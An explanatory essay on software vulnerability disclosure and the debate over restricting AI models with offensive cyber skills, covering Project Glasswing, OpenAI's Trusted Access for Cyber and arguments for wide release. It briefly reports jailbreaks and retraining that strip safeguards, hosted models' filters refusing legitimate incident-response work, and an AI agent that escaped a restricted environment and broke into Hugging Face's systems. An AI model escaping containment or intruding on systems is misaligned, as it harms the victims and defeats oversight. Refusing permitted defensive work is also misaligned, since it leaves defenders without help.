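# Restricting the Release of Offensive AI Cyber Capabilities, and How Attack and Defence Adapt to Each Other

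## Software flaws, exploits and the ways of disclosing them

Almost all software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider make a program do what its owner did not intend. Security specialists call such a mistake a vulnerability, or a flaw for short. For more than thirty years, the people who find vulnerabilities have argued about whom to tell, how much to tell them and when. AI developers now face the same argument on a larger scale, because frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, can find vulnerabilities and write programs that take advantage of them. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic judged its frontier model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model, under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences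 first. Criminals and state-associated groups also use AI in cyber operations, according to AI companies' own analyses cited in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

### The life of one flaw

In an invented example, a few volunteers maintain a library, a piece of code that other programmers build into their own products. The library opens image files, and is used by phone makers and the manufacturer of a hospital scanner. Eight years ago, one of the volunteers forgot to make it check the picture size stated in each file. A file with a false size can corrupt the program's memory, and a carefully built one can let an attacker take over the device.

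On 1 March a researcher notices the mistake. It is a zero-day, a vulnerability with no fix yet, in this case because the maintainers do not know of it. CERT/CC, a US centre that passes reports between finders and software makers, warns in its handbook on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, that "if one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can, too." An attacker could already have found this one at any time in those eight years.

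The next day the researcher writes privately to the maintainers and attaches a proof of concept, a short program that triggers the mistake. The maintainers check the report, rank it against the others waiting and start on a fix. Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret, an arrangement called an embargo. The maintainers would like to warn the phone makers, but a leak becomes more likely with each additional person told and each week that passes. Organisations differ on whether to share reports during an embargo. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the centre generally informs anyone it trusts who can contribute to the solution, as well as critical infrastructure sites it believes are at risk. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, declines requests to share by default because, in its experience, sharing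 raises the risk of leaks and slows fixes.

On 10 April the maintainers added a correction, called a patch, to the library's public code. An attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Google Project Zero therefore considers a public source code patch usually equivalent to public disclosure, even if nobody has marked it as a security fix. Finding a flaw from its patch used to take skill and time. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), written for the same team, reports that language models have shortened the work so much that it is now reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers exploit a flaw as soon as its patch appears.

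Two weeks later the maintainers publish an advisory, and the flaw gets a CVE. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue that gives every known vulnerability one standard name, according to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*. The researcher publishes the technical details. An attacker now only has to read them and build an exploit, a working program or procedure that takes advantage of the flaw.

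Phones remain vulnerable at this point because the phone maker still has to build the corrected library into its own system and ship an update. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, calls this delay the upstream patch gap. The patch gap proper is the time owners then take to install the update. Suppose the phone maker ships the update in June and most owners install it in July. The hospital stays exposed because the scanner's manufacturer has stopped issuing updates. During these months, attackers may also get hold of exploits that others have used, since copies may leak when a defender catches an exploit in use. Google Project Zero counts waiting for such a leak among attackers' most cost-effective options.

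### One skill for repair and attack

A security researcher and an attacker do the same work until the researcher privately reports the flaw. Each reads the code or feeds the program odd inputs, looks for behaviour its developers didn't intend, and works out whether an outsider could reach the flaw and what they would gain. The researcher needs more than a suspicion, because maintainers receive many reports too vague to reproduce. Silvanovich states that Project Zero's public tracker holds only flaws with a demonstrated effect on security. Researchers and attackers also both read patches. Project Zero's researchers check them for gaps, and have several times found that a first patch was incomplete or had introduced a new flaw. Attackers read them to learn about the original flaw.

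After that, the maintainer must write a fix that breaks nothing else and get it to every user. The attacker must make the exploit reliable, often by chaining several flaws together, but needs only one victim who has not updated. Google Project Zero long held that its typical report left an attacker with substantial further research to do. AI models have begun to do that research. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes a test on flaws in the Firefox browser in which Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Their scores were much closer on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real software, at 66.6 and 83.1 per cent respectively. A model that is only somewhat better at triggering flaws may therefore be far better at exploiting them.

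### From private reports to deadlines

At first, finders mostly reported flaws to the vendor, the company or project responsible for the software, and waited. Schneier (2007), in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, recalls that companies ignored these reports and sometimes threatened the senders with legal action. When researchers announced that a flaw existed but withheld the details, companies called it theoretical. Some finders turned to full disclosure, publishing a vulnerability to everyone at once. Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993, carried reports of flaws whether or not the vendor had responded. In Schneier's account, only full disclosure got software fixed, because a flaw harms users far more than the vendor until it embarrasses the vendor publicly. Schneier writes as an advocate and from memory, but the more cautious CERT/CC also found that,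 without a responsible channel, finders often felt they had to publish to force vendors to act.

Compromises on disclosure appeared in 2000. A hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy posted a policy to Bugtraq that gave vendors five working days to answer a report. In October CERT/CC announced that it would publish the flaws it received after 45 days, patched or not, with exceptions for cases such as active exploitation. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) presented this as a balance between the public's need to know and the vendors' need for time. ZDNet (2000) reported that the centre would still not publish exploit code. The dispute continued, and a year later Scott Culp, the manager of Microsoft's security response centre, called the open publication of flaws "information anarchy" (Schneier, 2001, *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*).

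Most of the industry settled on telling the maintainer privately first and publishing after a fix or a deadline. Promoters of this practice called it responsible disclosure, and the later, more neutral name is coordinated disclosure. Google's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Google's Project Zero team then imposed a 90-day deadline, which became the common standard. By July 2025 it had handled 2,131 flaws under that deadline and had published 95 of them without a patch. One vendor's response time improved by 40 per cent over seven years. Part of this gain may have come from delaying other people's reports, since the team acknowledges that some vendors moved its reports ahead of those without a deadline.

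From 2021, Project Zero also waited 30 days after a fix before publishing details, to give users time to install it. It dropped that wait on 13 November 2026. It now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the flaw has been fixed, and will cut this period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. It is making the cuts gradually because vendors warned that a sudden reduction would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, shortens the company's 90-day period to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, for reports from 1 January 2027.

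Both organisations reason that a flaw one finder's model can detect will not stay private for three months, because someone else's model will detect it too. They disagree about whether deadlines should depend on severity. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not whether attackers will find it, so Project Zero applies one deadline to everything. Anthropic varies its deadlines by severity, and still withholds full technical details for 30 days after a patch, a delay that Silvanovich considers no longer meaningful. To ease the load on maintainers, Anthropic includes a candidate patch with its report when it has one, and tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many findings.

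### GPT-2 and the staged release of a model

In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonation and spam at scale, not that they would use it for hacking. It published a much smaller version, a technical paper and the code for generating text, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. OpenAI called this partial release "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and cited the debates in cybersecurity as a precedent.

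In May the experiment became a staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI would publish increasingly large versions, with time between them to analyse risks and benefits. Models with 124 million, 355 million and 774 million parameters (weights) came out in February, May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, followed in November. Outside research groups studied the larger versions before the public had them.

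The restriction held partly because others chose to respect it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had publicly released a full-size model. The independent researcher Connor Leahy announced that he would publish his replica in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after discussions with the company and other researchers, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

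When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat and that motivated actors could build such models themselves. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version that was already public. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

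Opinion on OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 was split from the start. Many machine-learning researchers saw it as a publicity stunt that made the work harder to verify, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to set norms. EFF, a digital-rights group, held that OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not withholding was right. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had itself adopted a staged release, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but doubted that the fanfare was warranted. The absence of visible misuse doesn't settle the dispute, since it would be expected whether the precaution was useful or needless. Secrecy soon lost its value, because by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20, as Willison (2024) notes in *GPT-2 five years later*. Developers mostly tested their models, added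 protections and then released them, until Anthropic held back Mythos Preview.

### What can be released or withheld

"Releasing an offensive capability" can mean handing over any of several quite different things.

| Thing released | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|
| Model weights | The model itself, to run and modify without the developer. If anyone can download the weights, it is an open-weight model. |
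| Access to a hosted model | Use of the model on the developer's computers, which the developer can monitor and cut off |
| A version with fewer safeguards | Help with tasks that the usual training, filters and monitoring would stop |
| An individual flaw | Knowledge of one mistake in one piece of software |
| A working exploit | The means to attack that flaw at once |
| A tool | Software that searches for flaws or tests defences, including agentic offensive frameworks, which let an AI model run security-testing tools by itself |
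| A research method | Knowledge of how to build such a model or tool, or how to look for a kind of flaw |
| Test results | Evidence of what a model can do |

Developers and researchers have restricted each of these while releasing others. OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, only as a hosted service. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program adjusts a hosted model's safeguards for security professionals who apply. This is an example of tiered access, in which the capabilities users get depend on who they are and what they are authorised to do. Developers can also share a model's findings without releasing the model. Through its free OSS Scanner service, Anthropic runs its strongest models on the code of important open-source projects and sends the findings to the maintainers.

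Information about a single flaw can also be disclosed in parts. Under the trial that Willis announced in July 2025, Project Zero would name the vendor, the product and the date of a report within about a week, but withhold the technical details until the deadline. In 2000, CERT/CC was prepared to publish the details of a flaw but not an exploit for it. With GPT-2, OpenAI described its method and released the code for generating text, but withheld the code for training. A developer can also publish test results without releasing the model to the public, as Anthropic did with its 244-page system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) for Mythos Preview, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*.

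However, outsiders can use one available item to obtain another that has been withheld. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to drop its refusals. A customer of a hosted model may find a jailbreak, an input that gets past the model's safeguards, and so gain some of the capabilities of the less restricted version. A patch reveals the flaw it fixes, and a capable model can help turn that flaw into an exploit. Withholding an item therefore works only while outsiders cannot easily derive it from what is already available.

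### Where the views divide

Suppose a company has a new model that can find the flaw in the image library. Some people think the company should give the model to the maintainers and the phone makers first. Others think it should release the model widely, so that the hospital's own technicians can use it too. Still others want a government to control the release instead of the company.

Much of their disagreement is about facts. They disagree about whether the company can tell a maintainer from a thief when both ask for the same help, and whether it can keep the thief out. They also disagree about how many months will pass before a competitor or an open-weight model offers the same ability to everyone. If maintainers get a head start, a period when defenders have a capability that most attackers lack, it is disputed whether the patch will reach the phones, let alone the scanner, before that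 period ends. Two broader questions are whether defenders or attackers benefit more when a researcher publishes a flaw or a tool, and how the offence-defence balance will change as the models on both sides improve. This balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent attack.

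## The case for restricting access first

Supporters of restriction want defenders to have a powerful new model before anyone else. If the maintainers of the image library had such a lead, criminals who obtained a similar model a year later would find a flaw that most phones no longer had. The argument rests on four claims that evidence can support or undermine:

- The model gives attackers real help. If criminals can do as much with the models they already have, withholding a new one protects nobody and slows defenders down.
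- Few others have its equal. Once a rival offers the same ability to everyone, attackers will use the rival's model.
- The developer can pick out defenders, and the defenders can use the model. The restriction fails if a thief can pass for a maintainer, and it achieves little if real maintainers have no time to act on the results.
- The repairs outlast the lead. Owners must install the patches before attackers catch up, and the next model must not find just as many flaws in the same code.

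The last claim depends partly on how many flaws there are to find. Alex Stamos, who once led security at Facebook and Yahoo and now works at the security firm Corridor, described two possibilities in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Models may now be one step past human ability, with a "huge but finite pool of flaws" to find and fix, or every new model may reveal kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined. A head start would help defenders much more in the first case, because each repair would permanently shrink the pool. In the second, they would need a new head start with every model.

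Just Security accepts that restriction "only buys time" but says it suits hacking unusually well, because defenders can use a model to patch flaws almost as easily as attackers can use it to exploit them. It suggests that other dangerous abilities may need a different response.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after the company had spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage internal systems. It had not taken this precaution with any earlier model. In testing, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against a general release largely because of these skills, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous models, did not require the decision.

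The public learned of the model in March, after Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the draft warned of coming models that could exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders." Shares in seven security companies fell 5 to 11 per cent on the news.

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the chip maker Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase, several security companies and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Participants could use the model only for cybersecurity, on their own systems and on open-source code. They could search for flaws, examine compiled programs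 without the source code, and run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks to find weaknesses. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source organisations to help maintainers cope with the extra work. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

The choice of partners follows from the project's aim. A hospital cannot repair the operating system it runs, but Microsoft or the Linux developers can, and their patch protects every hospital that installs it. Giving a few dozen suppliers access to the model can therefore benefit a very large number of people who never use it.

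Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the company's reasons for restricting access. Anthropic had concluded that AI models could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it expected the ability to spread soon, possibly to developers who would not release it safely. Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from its general skill at coding and reasoning, and Platformer observed that every leading laboratory is trying to improve those skills. Anthropic also said that defending the world's software might take years, while models were likely to improve substantially within months.

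Anthropic's researchers worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that outside academics developed using already patched flaws. In one, models received 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Mythos Preview used 21 of them to run code of its own choosing. No other model did this under the same conditions, and the only other success on the public scoreboard, on two flaws, relied on a developer's private tools. A broader test gave models two hours for each of 898 flaws, with some standard protections turned off. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. These results support the claim that the model offers attackers real help, although Anthropic ran the trials of its own models, and the researchers gave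 each model a known flaw instead of asking it to find one.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Just Security had earlier described reports that the US administration was resisting a smaller expansion of 70 organisations. The new partners included suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors that the first group had barely covered. Anthropic selected organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, because thieves could reach the model through a partner with weak security.

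In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class as its own within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that they might release these models without safeguards against misuse. Stamos had estimated in April that open-weight models would catch up at finding flaws in about six months.

A short lead makes the case for restriction more urgent, because defenders have to start at once, but also weaker, because they may not have time to finish. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, far more than the roughly 200 it had given access. It therefore presented Glasswing as a first stage and planned to widen access once it had safeguards that could block attackers without blocking defenders. It hoped the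 whole effort would produce "a permanent advantage for defenders."

Later in June it publicly released Fable 5, a version of its newer Mythos 5 model with added safeguards. In October it moved the Glasswing partners into the Specialized Access tier of its Cyber Verification Program.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI introduced a different kind of programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing. GPT-5.3-Codex was then its most capable model for cyber work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) begins with the difficulty of judging a request by its wording. Someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may own the code and want to repair it, or may be preparing to attack its owner. A model that refuses every suspicious request turns away many honest people, so OpenAI decided to consider who was asking as well.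 Users who verified their identity would meet fewer refusals, but OpenAI still prohibited them from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without authorisation.

OpenAI also expected other developers to offer many models with strong cyber skills soon, including open-weight ones. Anthropic had concluded from a similar forecast that a small group should begin repairs immediately, whereas OpenAI concluded that as many defenders as possible should start using the tools. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

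A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI expanded its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." It wanted to admit people by clear criteria, such as proof of identity, and to automate the checks over time. Later that month it published an action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* reports that OpenAI argued against limiting such systems to a small group of approved partners. It wanted to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers could adapt.

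OpenAI has nevertheless restricted some of its models. On the day it expanded the programme, it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer refusals and additional skills such as analysing compiled programs. It offered this version only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. In May it gave defenders of critical infrastructure a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

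Anthropic withheld its most capable model from general release, while OpenAI released its most capable model to everyone with safeguards and withheld the version that refuses less. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the first preview of the restricted version was not meant to be significantly more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5. For restricted access, Anthropic looked for organisations whose software many others depend on, whereas OpenAI let individual researchers apply and judged them on their identity and intended work.

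Much of this depended on how far each company trusted its safeguards. In April, OpenAI considered its existing safeguards good enough to release its current models broadly, and expected versions of them to be enough for more powerful future models. In June, Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, nobody had developed safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. Both could have been right at the time, because they were describing different models. The research group Epoch AI compared about fifteen cyber tests and found that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

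Over the rest of the year the two programmes became more alike. Anthropic opened its most capable models to applicants through three tiers, and OpenAI had added levels of access, with stricter checks for the most permissive models. OpenAI expects to widen access as it gets better at verifying users, confirming that their work is authorised and detecting misuse.

### Three degrees of restriction

A framework published in 2025, before either programme existed, places these choices on a scale divided into three approaches. The general strategy, called differential access, is to shape who gets advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers.

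| Approach | Suited to | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk capabilities, such as those that open-weight models already offer | Everyone, with extra encouragement or funding for important defenders | Attackers can use them too, with little oversight |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk and some higher-risk capabilities | Vetted users, with more capability for those the developer trusts more | Checks are complex to run and may delay legitimate defenders |
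| Deny by Default | The highest-risk capabilities, such as those that would let a small criminal group attack like a state | A few carefully selected defenders | Everyone else is unprepared if an attacker steals or builds a similar model |

A developer starts by measuring what the model can do. The framework suggests a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The scale runs from 0, for no cyber skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. The developer tests several kinds of task and uses the highest score, so a model that scores 2 on one and 5 on another counts as a 5. Safeguards can lower the effective level and so allow a wider release. The developer also has to consider what others could add, because extra tools or further training can make a model considerably more capable at little cost.

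Next, the developer sets a goal, such as removing flaws from widely used open-source libraries, and looks for the defenders who can best achieve it. It considers whether each defender can use the model well and keep it secure, and how much other people depend on that defender's work. A model that excels at finding unknown flaws is more useful to a software maker than to a power company's incident response team, however important the power company is.

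The hardest cases are important organisations with few security staff, such as water utilities, schools and many hospitals. The framework suggests reaching them through their software suppliers and security providers. Alternatively, the developer or a government could keep the model and use it to test other people's systems as a service. Anthropic's OSS Scanner already does something similar for open-source projects.

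At its launch, Glasswing came close to Deny by Default, while Trusted Access for Cyber was a form of Manage Access. Under the framework, the choice of category should change with circumstances. As defenders repair old flaws, more of them can receive access, and when open-weight models match a restricted one, the developer may do better to promote access to the restricted one. The framework urges developers to look for ways to help defenders even under the strictest approach, because withholding a model from everyone leaves defenders unprepared for an attacker who builds or steals an equally capable one.

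### The charge of marketing

Critics had called OpenAI's restriction of GPT-2 a publicity stunt, and Anthropic met the same suspicion, since calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises its power. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Bruce Schneier, a long-time advocate of full disclosure, called the launch "very much a PR play" that had worked, because many reporters repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He expected OpenAI's rival announcement to serve the same purpose. In an interview featured in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"* (2026), he added that many smaller models were just as capable.

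Some evidence supports the charge. The security company Aisle reported that small, cheap public models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Schneier and David Lie pointed out in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that Anthropic had not published how often Mythos Preview raised false alarms. They considered this figure essential because a model that flags a lot of sound code needs skilled people to check its results, so it would be much less useful to an unskilled criminal.

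The programmer Simon Willison, who had no access to the model, defended the restriction on launch day in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). He conceded that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but thought the caution was justified in this case. He looked up one of Anthropic's examples, a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, and found a March 2026 patch to code that was indeed 27 years old. Maintainers had also noticed AI-generated reports improving before the announcement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on Linux, said they had gone from obvious rubbish to real findings about a month earlier. These reports support the wider warning about AI but not the claim that Mythos Preview was exceptional, because they came from people using other models.

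Independent tests bear more directly on that claim. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that an attacker must take over in 32 steps. The institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows a danger to small, poorly defended organisations but does not show how the model would fare against well-defended ones.

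Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) weighs the public evidence and places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, mostly on tests of exploit development, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The advance in finding flaws is less clear. Glasswing partners reported far more flaws than before, but they had also received a lot of free computing to look for them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, found one minor flaw and four false alarms in the model's results. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier AI tools.

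The accusation of marketing therefore applies more strongly to Anthropic's claims about finding flaws than to its claims about exploiting them. Schneier recognised the same distinction, and agreed that people alarmed by these models were right about the problem, even if nobody could predict exactly when it would arise.

In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson judged the cautious roll-out of Mythos justified but asked why Anthropic had released Fable only two months later if Mythos was so dangerous. Anthropic could answer that Fable had safeguards, and that the company had withheld Mythos Preview until such safeguards existed. Thompson himself thinks the company sincerely believes its safety arguments, which also happen to suit its business. If he is right, evidence of a commercial motive does not show that Anthropic invented the danger.

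Outsiders could judge the matter better with more data. Schneier and Lie, who called the decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness," asked for independent audits and mandatory publication of overall performance figures. Anthropic had taken a small step in this direction at the launch by publishing cryptographic hashes for many flaws that were still unpatched. Each hash is a string of characters computed from the details of a flaw. It does not reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that the company already had them in April.

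## The case for wide release

Even invited defenders could have trouble getting into Project Glasswing. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview and signed a contract, but weeks passed and he never got it. Someone who already had the model eventually ran it on curl's code and sent the maintainers a report, which Stenberg was happy with as an arrangement. Most defenders got neither access nor a report, and supporters of wide release think leaving them out does more harm than the restriction prevents.

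Joshua Saxe makes the case for wide release in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). Saxe founded the team at Meta that tests models' hacking skills, and later left to co-found a security company. He first points out that attackers and defenders can use the same models, so a public release is "not obviously bad for safety." He says the outcome depends on "who adopts the capabilities in what way and how fast."

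Saxe wants companies to offer their best hosted models widely, while watching for abuse and responding to it quickly. He also wants American companies to publish the weights of stronger models. Someone could accept one proposal and reject the other, because a company can cut off access to a hosted model but cannot recall published weights.

### Numbers, computing power and control

Saxe writes that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Defenders also control the software under attack and can check it with AI before they release it. The volunteers behind the image library, for example, could scan every new version before an attacker saw it. Saxe later told ChinaTalk that Google had found and fixed thousands of bugs, he thought in Chrome, apparently before attackers could exploit them.

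Saxe also thinks defenders have more to gain, because they are already losing. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, he recalls that whenever his employers had testers try to break in, the testers reached their goals "to an alarming degree." If skilled attackers can already enter almost any network, a better model adds little to their success, but AI agents could help defenders work through years of neglected repairs. Saxe credits the basic argument to Chris Rohlf, whose *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma* (2024) described defence as expensive and attack as cheap, and suggested that models able to find zero-days could become a powerful tool for security.

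Saxe doesn't expect a few dozen large companies to work out how to use that tool. He wants junior engineers, hobbyists and graduate students to have it too, because academics did much of the early work on fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of odd inputs to see what breaks.

However, defenders' total numbers and computing power are a poor measure of how well the weakest of them are protected. Google's computers, for example, don't protect the hospital with the unsupported scanner. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines organisations that spend little on security because they assume that few attackers will bother with them. AI makes each additional attack cheaper, so more attackers will target these organisations. It also lets attackers build exploits sooner, so the organisations would have to patch faster than today's best defenders do. Saxe accepts much of this.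 He told ChinaTalk that some companies have hundreds of security staff, while a regional hospital network may have an IT person and a colleague who "maybe learned some security." But restricting a model doesn't give the hospital more staff. The hospital depends on its suppliers whether or not the model is restricted, and the dispute is over whether they will fix enough vulnerabilities before attackers reach it.

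The claim that attackers already win also applies mainly to skilled attackers. A model that lets a beginner do a professional's work increases the number of people who can break in. Saxe himself expects that less advanced state hacking programmes, and possibly groups with no programme, may benefit more from AI than the leading powers do.

Saxe was less confident about defenders in March 2026, when he warned in *Dual-use AI security tools advantage attackers* that tools for finding flaws were improving while defensive tools lagged behind. By June he wrote that all the available evidence pointed to defenders benefiting more. The two positions are compatible if defensive tools catch up, and his July list urges the security community to build them and to fix basic weaknesses such as outdated software and missing login checks. If so, however, wide release helps defenders only if they also do a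 great deal of other work.

### What attackers want and what they already have

Saxe cites social engineering, the practice of tricking people into giving up passwords or money, as evidence that attackers will not suddenly overwhelm everyone. AI has been able to write convincing messages for several years, yet "the sky has not fallen." In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, Saxe explains that attackers choose the easiest method that achieves their aims. For most of them that is still a fraudulent email, a stolen password or a flaw with a published CVE, so a supply of new exploits would not change much.

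One reader answered with the FBI's figures for internet crime, in which reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. Those figures do not separate out AI's contribution, and the rise began before ChatGPT. Still, they make the absence of a visible catastrophe less reassuring. Saxe later told ChinaTalk that criminal gangs, like other businesses, adopt new technology at their own pace, and that the lack of large additional damage so far does not mean there will be none.

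He also argues that attackers have alternatives to hosted models. He estimates that open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and attackers can tune them for hacking. Attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on a hosted model because the provider's staff would be watching, so restricting it would mostly take it away from defenders. PentesterLab (2026), which teaches security testing, similarly says that an attacker who needs secrecy must make do with whatever open-weight model runs locally, whereas a company can use the best hosted model on its own code.

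Some attackers are less careful than this. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes state-linked operators who used ChatGPT and Gemini for help with interviews and coding assignments while obtaining remote jobs under false identities. The newsletter Resilient Cyber mentions a case, documented by OALABS, of an unsophisticated attacker who used Claude to breach 14 companies. These cases cannot show what share of attackers use hosted models, because companies can detect misuse of their own services but nobody sees how people use the models they run on their own machines. But they suggest that some of the people a stronger model would help most use hosted models.

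Saxe's proposal for hosted models therefore depends on how quickly a company notices abuse. The company can close an account within hours, but the customer keeps any exploit the model has already produced. Anthropic had planned to widen access once its safeguards were good enough, so better safeguards would greatly narrow its disagreement with Saxe. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that monitoring will matter less and less as people run powerful models on their own computers. That would weaken the case for restricting hosted models, but it would also remove a protection Saxe relies on.

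### Defenders who need their own copy

Safeguards on hosted models can also block a defender's work during an attack. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into some of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with hosted frontier models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

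The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers. They did in hours what would usually have taken days, and no attack data or credentials left the company. The intruder turned out to be an OpenAI model that had escaped from a restricted environment. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, argued in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that the episode showed why open models make defence easier.

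Hugging Face had already argued for open models in April, in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). It points out that an organisation with sensitive data can adapt an open model to its own systems, inspect the surrounding software and keep everything behind its own firewall. It also attributes Mythos Preview's success to the whole system around the model, including computing power and specialised software, so defenders with expertise might achieve similar results with smaller models.

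On 24 July, many companies endorsed open weights in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that had more than 270 signatories by early August. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI regardless, and that defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. They also warned against relying on a few closed models, because each is a single point of failure and outsiders may be unable to see its faults. Red Hat, which sells open-source software and signed the letter, compared doubts about open models with the early doubts about Linux.

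Most of the signatories also have a business reason to support open weights. Shepard (2026) notes in Fortune that wider adoption of open-weight models could increase sales of chips from firms like Nvidia. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it sells access to closed models. Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation signed the letter and took part in Glasswing, so supporting open weights in general does not commit a company to publishing the weights of a model like Mythos.

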